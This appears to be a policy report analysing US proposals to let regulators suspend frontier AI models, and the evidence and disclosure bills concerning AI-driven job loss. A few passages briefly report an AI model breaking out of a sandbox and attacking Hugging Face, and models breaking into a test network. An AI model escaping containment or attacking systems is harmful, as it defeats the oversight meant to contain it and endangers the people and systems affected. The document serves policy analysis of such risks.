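| | Who decides | What the government must show | Role of the courts |
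|---|---|---|---|
| June export-control order | Commerce Department | No published test | Very limited |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Review of final orders |
| Senate talks | Federal government | Model is unsafe | Review if the company sues |
| Anthropic's draft | A court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Approval before any block |

American workplace law already uses both approaches. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out at once, and the operator can contest the order afterward. In most other workplaces, inspectors have no such power, and the Labor Department must ask a federal judge to act. Mines have the stricter rule partly because a roof can collapse before a court rules.

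Going to court first need not be slow, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the emergency is serious enough. Such an order usually lasts up to 14 days. Proof is the bigger obstacle, since a judge would have to decide, perhaps from classified evidence and laboratory results, that a catastrophe was imminent and not merely possible. This requirement might have protected Anthropic in June, which said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, but it might also protect a developer whose model was dangerous in ways that were hard to prove.

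A compromise would let the secretary act alone for the first 14 days and then require a judge's approval to continue. The secretary could still act as quickly as under the FRONTIER Act's provisional order, but the period without court review would be about two-thirds shorter.

### Powers that don't depend on an emergency

Some proposals would involve the government earlier. The AI Safety Board bill would give it access to a model 45 days before release. Testers can learn a good deal in that time. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours on AISI's Zero Energy network, so eleven attempts would take about 20 days even if testers ran them one after another. But the testers would need to have their tests ready, and AISI took five months to build that one. The 45-day wait is also long by industry standards, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

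Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants federal experts to do the testing themselves. At a hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, she argued that the government should lead, using the national laboratories and its specialists in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security. She contrasted a government testing system with "self-certification" by companies (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). In October she released a framework on catastrophic AI risks, the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

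Testing just before release comes too late for some dangers, such as a model escaping during development. The model that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Dario Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would add earlier safeguards by placing evaluators inside the laboratories and giving the government power to block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

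A fixed wait spares officials from having to prove anything or single out a company. However, it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones, and its benefit depends on what testers find during the wait. Someone would also have to decide whether a new model is "much stronger", and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that theirs is not.

Trahan now wants to add a power to order fixes. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes an updated FRONTIER Act that would let the government pause a model or require particular fixes if its developer "fails to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk". In the July bill, licensed verifiers recommend corrective actions, but the bill sets no fine for declining to take them.

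The difference would matter for ordinary safety failures. If a model's filter missed one in five requests for help with a pathogen, but nobody seemed about to release one, the secretary might be unable to show the imminent risk that an emergency order requires. Under Trahan's revision, the government could order the developer to repair the filter by a set date. This seems to be the most useful of the proposed changes, because most safety problems call for a repair rather than a shutdown.

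The power to issue corrective orders is also broader than the emergency power, because an official who doesn't have to show an emergency can intervene much more often. The word "adequately" also leaves room for disagreement. Congress would need to decide whether corrective orders should carry the same time limits and hearing rights as emergency orders. Since the danger is less urgent, there is little reason to make a developer wait for a judge to review an order.

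Trahan would also require developers to report near misses. If the agency that receives those reports can pause a model because of them, developers will have a reason to define a near miss narrowly. The law could reduce that incentive by promising lighter penalties to developers that report problems early and fix them.

### Fines beside revenue

The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting and assessment rules and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to its securities filing of November 2. The maximum fines would be about 0.5% and 5% of that daily revenue.

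Whether a fine of $10 million a day deters a developer depends on what it would earn by disobeying. Suppose a suspended model brings in $60 million a day and costs $25 million a day to run. Keeping it online would leave $35 million a day before the fine and $25 million after it. A developer that defied a 90-day order would pay up to $900 million in fines and still make a profit of more than $2 billion.

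Few executives would make that bet, because the bill has stronger sanctions than the fine. Anyone who willfully violated an emergency order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The attorney general could also get an injunction without proving irreparable harm, and a company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court. Breaking the bill's other rules carries a fine of $1 million per violation but no criminal penalty, so a rich developer could still treat a single fine as a business expense.

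Fixed fines also have less effect as companies grow. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or about $15 million a day, so a $10 million fine would have equaled two-thirds of a day's revenue. A year later, it would equal one-twentieth of a day's revenue. For a small developer with revenue of $50 million a year, the same fine would equal 73 days' revenue.

Fines based on a percentage of revenue would treat companies of different sizes more evenly. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. If Anthropic's revenue were $17 billion every quarter, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Congress could keep the fixed amounts as a minimum for developers that have no revenue yet and add a percentage for the rest.

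### Acting too late and acting wrongly

The first argument for a strong power is that a model can cause harm faster than the government can respond. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours to break into AISI's test network, so a dangerous model could do a great deal of damage before a department had finished giving notice. Once someone has stolen a model's weights or a developer has published them, no order can bring them back. If the government must wait for proof of imminent harm, it may not be able to issue an order until it is too late for the order to help.

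But no legal process is fast enough to stop an attack that is already under way. The developer can cut off an attacker's account in seconds, and usually has good reason to. A government power to stop models matters most when the developer and the government disagree about the danger, as they did over Fable 5. In those cases, the evidence is also likely to be disputed, and the government is most likely to be wrong.

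Even well-judged orders will usually look wrong afterward. Suppose suspending a model costs its developer and customers $1 billion, and the feared catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm. The order is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe. A secretary who acted whenever the chance was 2% would be right to do so every time, yet 49 of every 50 orders would stop a model that would not have caused the catastrophe. Congress and the public would see those orders as false alarms, so punishing officials for every unnecessary order would make them too cautious.

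Suspensions can also make people less safe. Anthropic said that defenders used the disputed ability every day to find and fix flaws in computer systems. An order that removes a model from hospitals and banks helps attackers if they switch to a rival's model. This is a reason to restrict particular uses or users rather than withdraw a model altogether.

The other main worry is political misuse, and the June order gave critics some reason for it. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of targeting the company. Amazon's reported findings offer an innocent explanation, but the government's secrecy made it hard to tell which explanation was correct. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the commerce secretary, who reportedly issued the June order. A president who wanted to punish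 a developer could ask the secretary for a 45-day provisional order, which no court could review on ordinary grounds while it lasted.

This danger would exist even without a new power, because the government could still use export controls. A statute reduces the danger only if it replaces the improvised powers and lets someone outside the department check the evidence early. The FRONTIER Act partly replaces those powers but does not provide enough early outside review.

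The department would also need the technical expertise to evaluate models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the under secretary's position comes from a single line in the bill's definitions. The sponsors' summary of the bill mentions no funding for the office. The secretary's emergency power would take effect on enactment, even if the department had no one who could test a model. Without technical staff, an official would be more likely both to miss a real danger and to shut down a safe model, so funding such staff would help address the concerns of both sides.

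## Is AI job loss large enough to call for federal law?

The FRONTIER Act would not let the commerce secretary suspend a model for putting people out of work, however many jobs it replaced. Whether Congress should deal with job loss in some other AI law depends on three separate claims:

- AI is already reducing employment in some jobs.
- AI will displace workers across the whole economy.
- A federal law specific to AI is the right response.

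Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. AI could be reducing the number of jobs for young programmers without ever doing the same for nurses or electricians. And someone who expects mass displacement might still prefer to handle it through unemployment insurance and taxes, which can help people regardless of why they lost their jobs.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracked 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The study ranked occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations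 and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed group therefore fell by 19% relative to the less exposed group, up from 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the tasks themselves.

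A 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Suppose 1,000 young people work in customer service and 1,000 in construction. If 100 of the customer service workers had gone into construction instead, the groups would be 900 and 1,100, a gap of 18%, even though everyone would have a job.

The study also doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of it appeared before ChatGPT. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) led with a 16% relative decline that allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the same researchers' summary of their new results, acknowledges that estimates of that kind have since become more sensitive to modeling choices. But it also points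 out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the main rival explanation.

Newer evidence concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, identified public companies whose share prices moved with the weekly use of agents, then compared their job postings. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, companies one standard deviation more exposed by this measure had 4.73% lower growth in postings over six months. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so the measure may partly pick out companies that were already likely to struggle.

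### What happens at firms that adopt AI

Two Danish studies looked at individual firms to see whether those that hire less are the ones using AI, which comparing occupations can't show. The studies reached different answers.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations where AI chatbots seemed most likely to matter, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the decline.

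Denmark's central bank found a larger effect in later data. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. Relative to non-adopters, employment at these firms was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers. These firms employ too few people to affect Danish employment as a whole.

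In contrast, an American study of more than 21,000 firms, *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian 2026), found that firms that adopted AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over the next two years. The heaviest spenders increased entry-level headcount by 12%. All the firms use Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software. But adopters were already growing faster and were more likely to have venture capital. A startup that has just raised $50 million will probably buy AI tools and hire people in the same year, without one causing the other.

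### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it compares | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Occupations differ in other ways, such as pandemic overhiring |
| Tsyvinski | Companies whose share prices track agent use more or less closely | Investors may be reacting to something else |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish adopters and non-adopters | The data end in December 2024 |
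| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms and their own earlier trends | Growth might have slowed anyway |
| Kharazian | American firms before and after adopting AI | Growing firms buy more AI |

Timing probably explains part of the disagreement between the Danish studies, since much of the gap in the central bank's study opened after the chatbot study's data ended. Another possible reason is that AI can reduce employment at firms that don't use it. If a translation agency doesn't use AI and loses clients to a rival that does, it will hire fewer translators, and comparing the two agencies would understate the harm.

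Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, several clerical occupations rank high on how much of their work AI could do but low on how much their workers use it. Results on timing also conflict. Brookings describes one study that found that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and while interest rates were rising. The Federal Reserve has now begun raising rates again, which will make the next year's data harder to interpret.

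On balance, it seems likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs. Nobody has reliably measured by how much.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of those cuts, or 21%, according to a Chinese financial site's account of the report (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Cuts blamed on AI had risen 160% while total cuts fell, so the increase may reflect a change in the reasons employers give more than a change in what they do.

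The monthly figures swing too much to measure AI's effect on jobs. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. The count depends on when large companies announce their plans, some of which will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

Companies have good reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Brookings notes that it is more flattering for a chief executive to blame layoffs on AI than to admit hiring too many people after the pandemic. In February 2026 Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, and cited AI as a reason. But Block had more than doubled its workforce since 2019, so it might have made some of those cuts without AI. A company might also lay people off to pay for AI computing, in which case AI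 would cause the layoffs without taking over the workers' tasks.

Surveys suggest less job loss than layoff announcements do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) found widespread adoption but little perceived effect on employment, according to Humlum and Vestergaard's summary.

Layoff counts can also understate AI's effect. They don't capture an employer's decision to stop recruiting graduates, and both the Stanford researchers and the Danish central bank found that most of the change was in reduced hiring. A marketing agency that closes because its clients now write their own advertisements with AI would probably blame lost business rather than AI.

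Asking employers for details could improve the count. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), a trade article, reports that Challenger and the data company Lightcast think an employer citing AI should name the work that AI changes. An investigator could check a statement like "We are closing 200 claims-processing jobs because software now handles routine claims," but not one like "We are becoming an AI-first company."

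Even if AI caused every job cut attributed to it, the total would be small for the American labor market. Employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. The AI-related cuts announced in eleven months come to less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges over the same period.

### The economy as a whole

Yale's Budget Lab looks for economy-wide displacement by tracking the share of workers in each kind of job. If AI were automating jobs at scale, those shares should change faster and the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. Thirty-three months after ChatGPT's release, the lab found the shares broadly stable, its researchers wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. An October 2026 update still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*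 (2026).

The Yale and Stanford results are compatible. If workers under 26 make up a tenth of an occupation and their number falls by a fifth, the occupation shrinks by only 2%, which would be hard to detect in the national mix of occupations. The Stanford researchers found no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

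In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report a larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The two organizations calculated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict, a shortfall equal to about 1% of all American jobs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

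The latest national job figures are mixed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, its lowest since January 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). Unemployment can be low even when demand for workers is weak, because people who stop looking for jobs aren't counted as unemployed. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) notes that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. Lower immigration is one likely reason. Even if all 1 million had stayed in the labor force and failed to find work, unemployment would be only about 4.6%.

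### Forecasts and what has happened since

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast could still come true, but little of it has happened so far. For unemployment to reach even 10%, about 10 million more people would have to become unemployed. That is possible, because unemployment rose from 4.4% to 10% between May 2007 and October 2009, though a financial crisis caused that rise.

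Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, made a narrower forecast that has already failed. He worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years for their group, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this against the government's household survey for June to August. Graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, which raised the rate by almost two percentage points. However, these figures count graduates as employed even if they did not get the kind of job they wanted, such as a would-be programmer working in a café.

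Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known forecast among economists who expect modest effects. He estimated that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be worthwhile for about a quarter of those within ten years, or about 5% of all tasks. If AI cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%, the economy would produce less than 1% more from the same labor and equipment. Humlum and Vestergaard express this as a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

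The small employment effects so far fit Acemoglu's forecast better than Amodei's. But Acemoglu relied on early estimates of what AI could do, and models can now finish some software projects that would take a skilled person days. If AI could profitably do 20% of tasks with the same cost saving per task, Acemoglu's method would give a productivity gain about four times as large. The method would still not predict job losses, because lower prices for a service can increase demand for the workers who provide it.

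The World Economic Forum expects AI to make little net difference to the number of jobs. It projects 89 million net new jobs by 2032, only 400,000 of them from AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy* news page. Disruption could still be large if AI destroyed millions of jobs and created slightly more. Past technologies also took years or decades to affect employment data, as Brookings points out, so the lack of a clear effect since 2022 is weak evidence about 2030.

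### Should Congress act before the harm is clear?

Waiting to legislate is less dangerous for job loss than for a pandemic, because job losses usually build up over months or years and the government can replace some of the lost income afterward.

Still, some losses last. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a serious recession started out earning about 9% less, and that the difference took ten years to disappear. If AI is closing off first jobs in some careers, help that arrives in 2030 will come late for someone who graduated in 2026.

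Emergency programs also work badly when the government hasn't prepared. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's pay. As a result, many people received more than they had earned. Modernizing those systems now would help in any recession, whether or not AI caused it.

But a law aimed at particular occupations could easily pick the wrong ones. According to Brookings, experts ten years ago expected automation to threaten routine factory and office work most. A retraining law written then might have moved truck drivers into coding, one of the occupations where the Stanford researchers now see fewer entry-level jobs.

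Congress could pass a law that takes effect only if conditions worsen, so that it would not have to rely on a forecast. Unemployment insurance already has a program that extends benefits automatically when a state's unemployment passes certain levels. A similar law could take effect after a prolonged fall in employment among young workers, and Congress would not have to agree on whether AI was responsible.

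The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues for a more modest response in *AI and the Labor Market*. It thinks any effect of AI on net employment is probably positive and recommends better tracking by the Labor Department. That recommendation fits the present evidence well, since much of the disagreement is about measurement, but better data would not help people who had already lost work.

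### Is ordinary unemployment and tax policy enough?

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs, whether software replaced them or their employer went bankrupt. A claims processor in either situation has the same rent to pay, so it would be hard to justify helping only those replaced by software.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that Congress let lapse in 2022, helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It tied help to the cause of a layoff, so workers had to show that trade had contributed to theirs. A study by Benjamin Hyman found that those who qualified earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who did not. But AI's part in a layoff is much harder to establish than that of imports, which investigators can look up in trade statistics.

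Unemployment insurance would miss much of the harm that researchers have found so far. It generally requires recent earnings, so a graduate who never gets a first job usually receives nothing. It also does little for people who keep their jobs but earn less. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) estimated that workers in high-exposure occupations were losing $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each of 5.8 million people, and found no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford researchers found little adjustment in base pay, so the wage effect is uncertain. If it is real, tax credits for low earners would help more than unemployment benefits.

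Tax policy also affects how often employers choose software over people. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. An employer could therefore save money by automating a job even when the software did it no more efficiently than a person. Congress could narrow that difference by cutting payroll taxes, without having to define AI.

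Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants the government to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This would help people who want work and not just an income, but 1.5 million jobs at $60,000 each, for example, would cost $90 billion a year in wages alone.

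These policies could deal with most of the job loss measured so far. Amodei's scenario would strain them, because at 10% unemployment many more people would need benefits while fewer paid payroll taxes. Congress might need to tax profits or capital more heavily. Even in that scenario, it would need a very large budget law rather than rules for AI developers.

### Does job loss belong in a safety bill?

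The best reason to mention employment in a safety bill is that AI developers have information about jobs that the government lacks. The Stanford researchers could tell which occupations used AI to automate tasks only because Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude. Anthropic could stop publishing it, and other developers don't have to publish anything comparable. A bill that already requires developers to file reports could also require anonymous, standardized figures on the kinds of work their models are used for. This would take little extra effort and make the next studies more reliable.

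The case for putting broader worker programs in the same bill is weaker. In the House, the Ways and Means Committee handles taxes and unemployment insurance, while the Education and Workforce Committee handles most labor law. Adding those subjects gives more committees a chance to delay a bill its supporters consider urgent. It would also be hard to make frontier developers responsible for job losses, because an employer can replace workers with a cheap model far below the bills' computing threshold.

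A combined bill might still help workers if it were the only AI bill likely to pass. Members who care mainly about jobs could refuse to support safety rules unless the bill also included worker provisions, because Congress might not return to AI for years. That is a reasonable bargaining position, but it depends on what the worker provisions would do. A requirement to announce layoffs, for example, would not help people whom employers never hired.

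## What bills would do about job loss

Proposals on AI job loss would measure it, require employers to give notice of it, retrain workers, compensate them, or slow the use of AI at work. The most detailed federal proposals focus on measurement and notice. Plans to compensate workers are mostly still outlines or studies, and the strictest proposal to slow employers' use of AI is a state bill.

### The federal layoff notice

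The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 already requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs. It covers employers with 100 or more employees, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. An employer must give notice if it lays off at least 500 people at a workplace within 30 days, or at least 50 who make up about a third of the workforce there. It must also give notice if it closes a workplace, or a whole unit within one, and at least 50 people lose their jobs.

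The employer must notify the state, the local government, and the workers or their union. It generally doesn't have to explain why it is cutting the jobs. No federal agency enforces the act, so workers who get no notice have to sue, and they can win up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

The June draft would keep the 60 days and add a statement about AI to the notice. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, if AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to say so and describe the AI and its use. The employer would also have to estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI and list any steps it had taken to retrain workers before the layoff. The Labor Department would have 300 days from enactment to issue guidance on what counts as a substantial factor, and the rule would apply after a year.

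The draft requires this statement only for a "mass layoff", which the WARN Act treats separately from a "plant closing". An insurer that closed a 400-person call center because software now answers the calls would have to give 60 days' notice but would not have to mention the software. Congress could fix this by adding the words "or plant closing".

Enforcement would also be weak. The draft adds no new penalty, and a good-faith statement satisfies the rule even if the percentage turns out to be wrong. Workers could argue that a notice without the statement was invalid and claim back pay, but they would first need evidence that AI was a substantial factor.

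The section also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It adds a rule to the WARN Act that would start one year after "the date of enactment of this Act". In that position, "this Act" would mean the WARN Act, which Congress passed in 1988. A court would probably work out what the drafters meant, but naming the new act would remove the doubt.

### Quarterly reports to the Labor Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in November 2025 that doesn't depend on layoff notices. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require every publicly traded company and federal agency to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would have to report how many:

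- people they laid off because AI replaced or automated their work
- people they hired because of AI
- people they were retraining because of AI
- vacated jobs they had decided not to fill because AI now did the work

Each number would include only changes "substantially due" to AI. The department would publish the results within 60 days of each quarter's end and analyze the net effect on jobs every two quarters. Two House Democrats and the Republican delegate from Guam introduced a House version in June (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

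Stock market listing would determine which companies had to report first, but it is a poor guide to size, even though the Office of Sen. Warner (2025) describes the bill as covering "major companies". A listed biotechnology firm with 12 employees would have to report from the start, while a privately owned retailer with 50,000 would report only if the Labor Department included it in regulations due 180 days after enactment.

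The count of unfilled jobs is the bill's most useful feature, because the best evidence suggests that AI has so far reduced hiring more than it has increased layoffs. But the count would miss some of these jobs, because it covers only positions that someone held during the prior quarter. If an accountant left in January and the company decided in August to use software instead, the company would not have to report the job, because nobody held it from April to June. The bill also wouldn't count a new job that a growing company decided not to create.

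The bill is also weak because it sets no penalty for a company that reports nothing or gives false figures. But it lets the department collect the answers through existing Census Bureau surveys, and federal law already requires companies to answer some of the bureau's business surveys. Using a mandatory survey would give the requirement some force without a new enforcement system.

### What employers have disclosed so far

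New York has collected data on layoffs tied to automation the longest. Since March 2025, the notice that employers must file at least 90 days before a mass layoff or closing has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

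National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. It suggests that either AI isn't contributing to mass layoffs in the state or employers aren't reporting its role.

By a rough calculation, if AI or automation had contributed to layoffs at 5% of the companies and all had answered honestly, the chance that none of the 160 would tick the box is less than 1 in 3,000. If the true share were 1%, the chance would be about 1 in 5. So the result is hard to reconcile with a sizable effect if the companies answered honestly, but it could be accurate if very few of them had automated the jobs.

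Nationally, employers attributed 21% of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026 to AI. New York's filings needn't match that figure, because it counts jobs rather than companies and a few large employers can dominate it. Companies also have more reason to mention AI to investors, who may reward a plan to automate, than on a state form, where ticking the box brings them no benefit and perhaps bad publicity.

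The form's legal basis is also uncertain because New York added the question without amending its layoff law. Employers may therefore not know whether they have to answer or how much automation counts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill from January, would write the disclosure into the statute.

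New York's legislature has also passed a broader reporting bill. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) says it would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. The bill's sponsors and union leaders then urged Governor Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

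Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has explicitly required employers that issue federal WARN notices to tell the state's Labor Department whether the job cuts are related to their use of AI "or another technological change," according to Proskauer. The rule covers closings as well as mass layoffs, so it avoids the gap in the June draft. But a "yes" doesn't distinguish AI from other technology, and the law doesn't ask for a percentage. The rule has also been in force for only two months, which is too short a time to judge how honestly employers answer.

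Starting in July 2027, California will also require employers to make extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 951, on September 30. It leaves the state's notice period, size thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The state must publish a quarterly summary of the technological displacement that employers report.

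These notice rules and existing labor laws regulate employers, so they would almost certainly survive the June draft's preemption clause. Samp and colleagues explain that the clause covers only laws that specifically regulate what a developer does before deploying a model.

### An employer that cuts 600 jobs

Suppose a publicly traded insurer has 2,000 full-time employees at one office and will lay off 600 of them on March 1, 2028. Its managers attribute 40% of the cuts, or 240 jobs, to software that now handles routine claims. The table shows what the insurer would have to disclose if each rule applied to it, assuming for state rules that the office is in that state.

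| Rule | Recipients | What it must disclose about AI | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARN Act today | Workers, state and local officials | Nothing | January 1 |
| June draft | Workers, state and local officials | AI was a substantial factor; its type and use; the 40% estimate; any retraining | January 1 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | US Labor Department | 240 layoffs, plus hires, retraining and unfilled jobs due to AI | April 30 |
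| New York's form | State Labor Department | A ticked box and the name of the technology | December 2, 2027 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | State Labor Department | The layoffs relate to AI or another technological change | With the WARN notice |
| California's SB 951 | Workers, state and local officials | AI or other automated technology caused the layoffs | January 1 |

The insurer could legally avoid most of these disclosures. The WARN Act doesn't count people who leave voluntarily. If 101 workers accepted buyouts, the insurer would lay off 499, fewer than 500 and only a quarter of the office. It would then owe no federal notice, and therefore no statement under the June draft or SB 5. New York and California would still require notice, because their laws cover smaller layoffs. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* puts New York's threshold as low as 25 workers.

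The insurer could also close its whole claims department and treat the cuts as a closing, which the June draft's rule doesn't cover. Or it could hire a contractor that uses the same software and attribute the layoffs to outsourcing.

The simplest method would be to describe the layoffs as "restructuring to reduce costs". This would be true, since the insurer uses the software to reduce costs. Under the June draft, workers who disagreed would have to show that the insurer had not made the statement in good faith. An internal presentation attributing 240 job cuts to the software would be strong evidence, but few workers would see it.

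Fisher Phillips notes that the June draft's whistleblower section would protect workers who report violations of federal law on the use of AI, whether or not their employer develops AI. An employee who gave the presentation to the Labor Department would probably be protected from retaliation, but the department doesn't enforce the WARN Act, so it couldn't do much with the report.

The insurer would find it harder to avoid the Clarity Act by rearranging the cuts. The bill counts layoffs across the whole company, however few at each office, and the 101 buyouts would be reported as jobs left unfilled if AI was the reason. But the insurer would still decide which cuts were due to AI, and it would face no penalty under the bill for answering "none".

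Every one of these rules would be harder to evade if employers had to report what software they adopted and what work it took over, instead of why they cut jobs. For example, an insurer could defend almost any opinion about why it cut 600 jobs, but it would find it harder to deny that it bought claims software in June, that the software handled 70% of claims by December, and that 240 people used to do that work.

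### Better data and forecasts

The June draft's workforce title would also pay for research. It would create a research hub in the Labor Department, let the department hire up to 20 AI experts, and add questions about AI to federal surveys. A pilot project would track which occupations workers move into when they leave jobs that AI affects. This would help show whether a displaced bookkeeper finds other office work or ends up in a lower-paid job.

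The largest sum, $18 million, would go to employment forecasts. The Labor Department would choose at least 15 occupations and publish yearly forecasts of how many people each will employ two, four and eight years later. Each forecast would be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so employment should fall inside it about 60% of the time, or for about nine of 15 occupations. The ranges would probably be too wide if 14 fell inside and too narrow if only four did.

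The department would have to score its own forecasts publicly, which would discourage vague or overconfident predictions. But this duty would end too early to test the long-range forecasts properly. If the draft became law in July 2027 and the department used all the time allowed, the first eight-year forecasts would run to September 2036. The duty would end in July 2037, before the next year's eight-year forecasts ended. Congress would need to extend it by several years to learn whether the department can predict that far ahead.

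The draft relies on developers and employers to volunteer anonymized data on how people use AI. The government could not use this data for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases, which would encourage companies to take part. But a company could withdraw as soon as its figures became embarrassing, and the remaining data might then make AI look less disruptive than it is.

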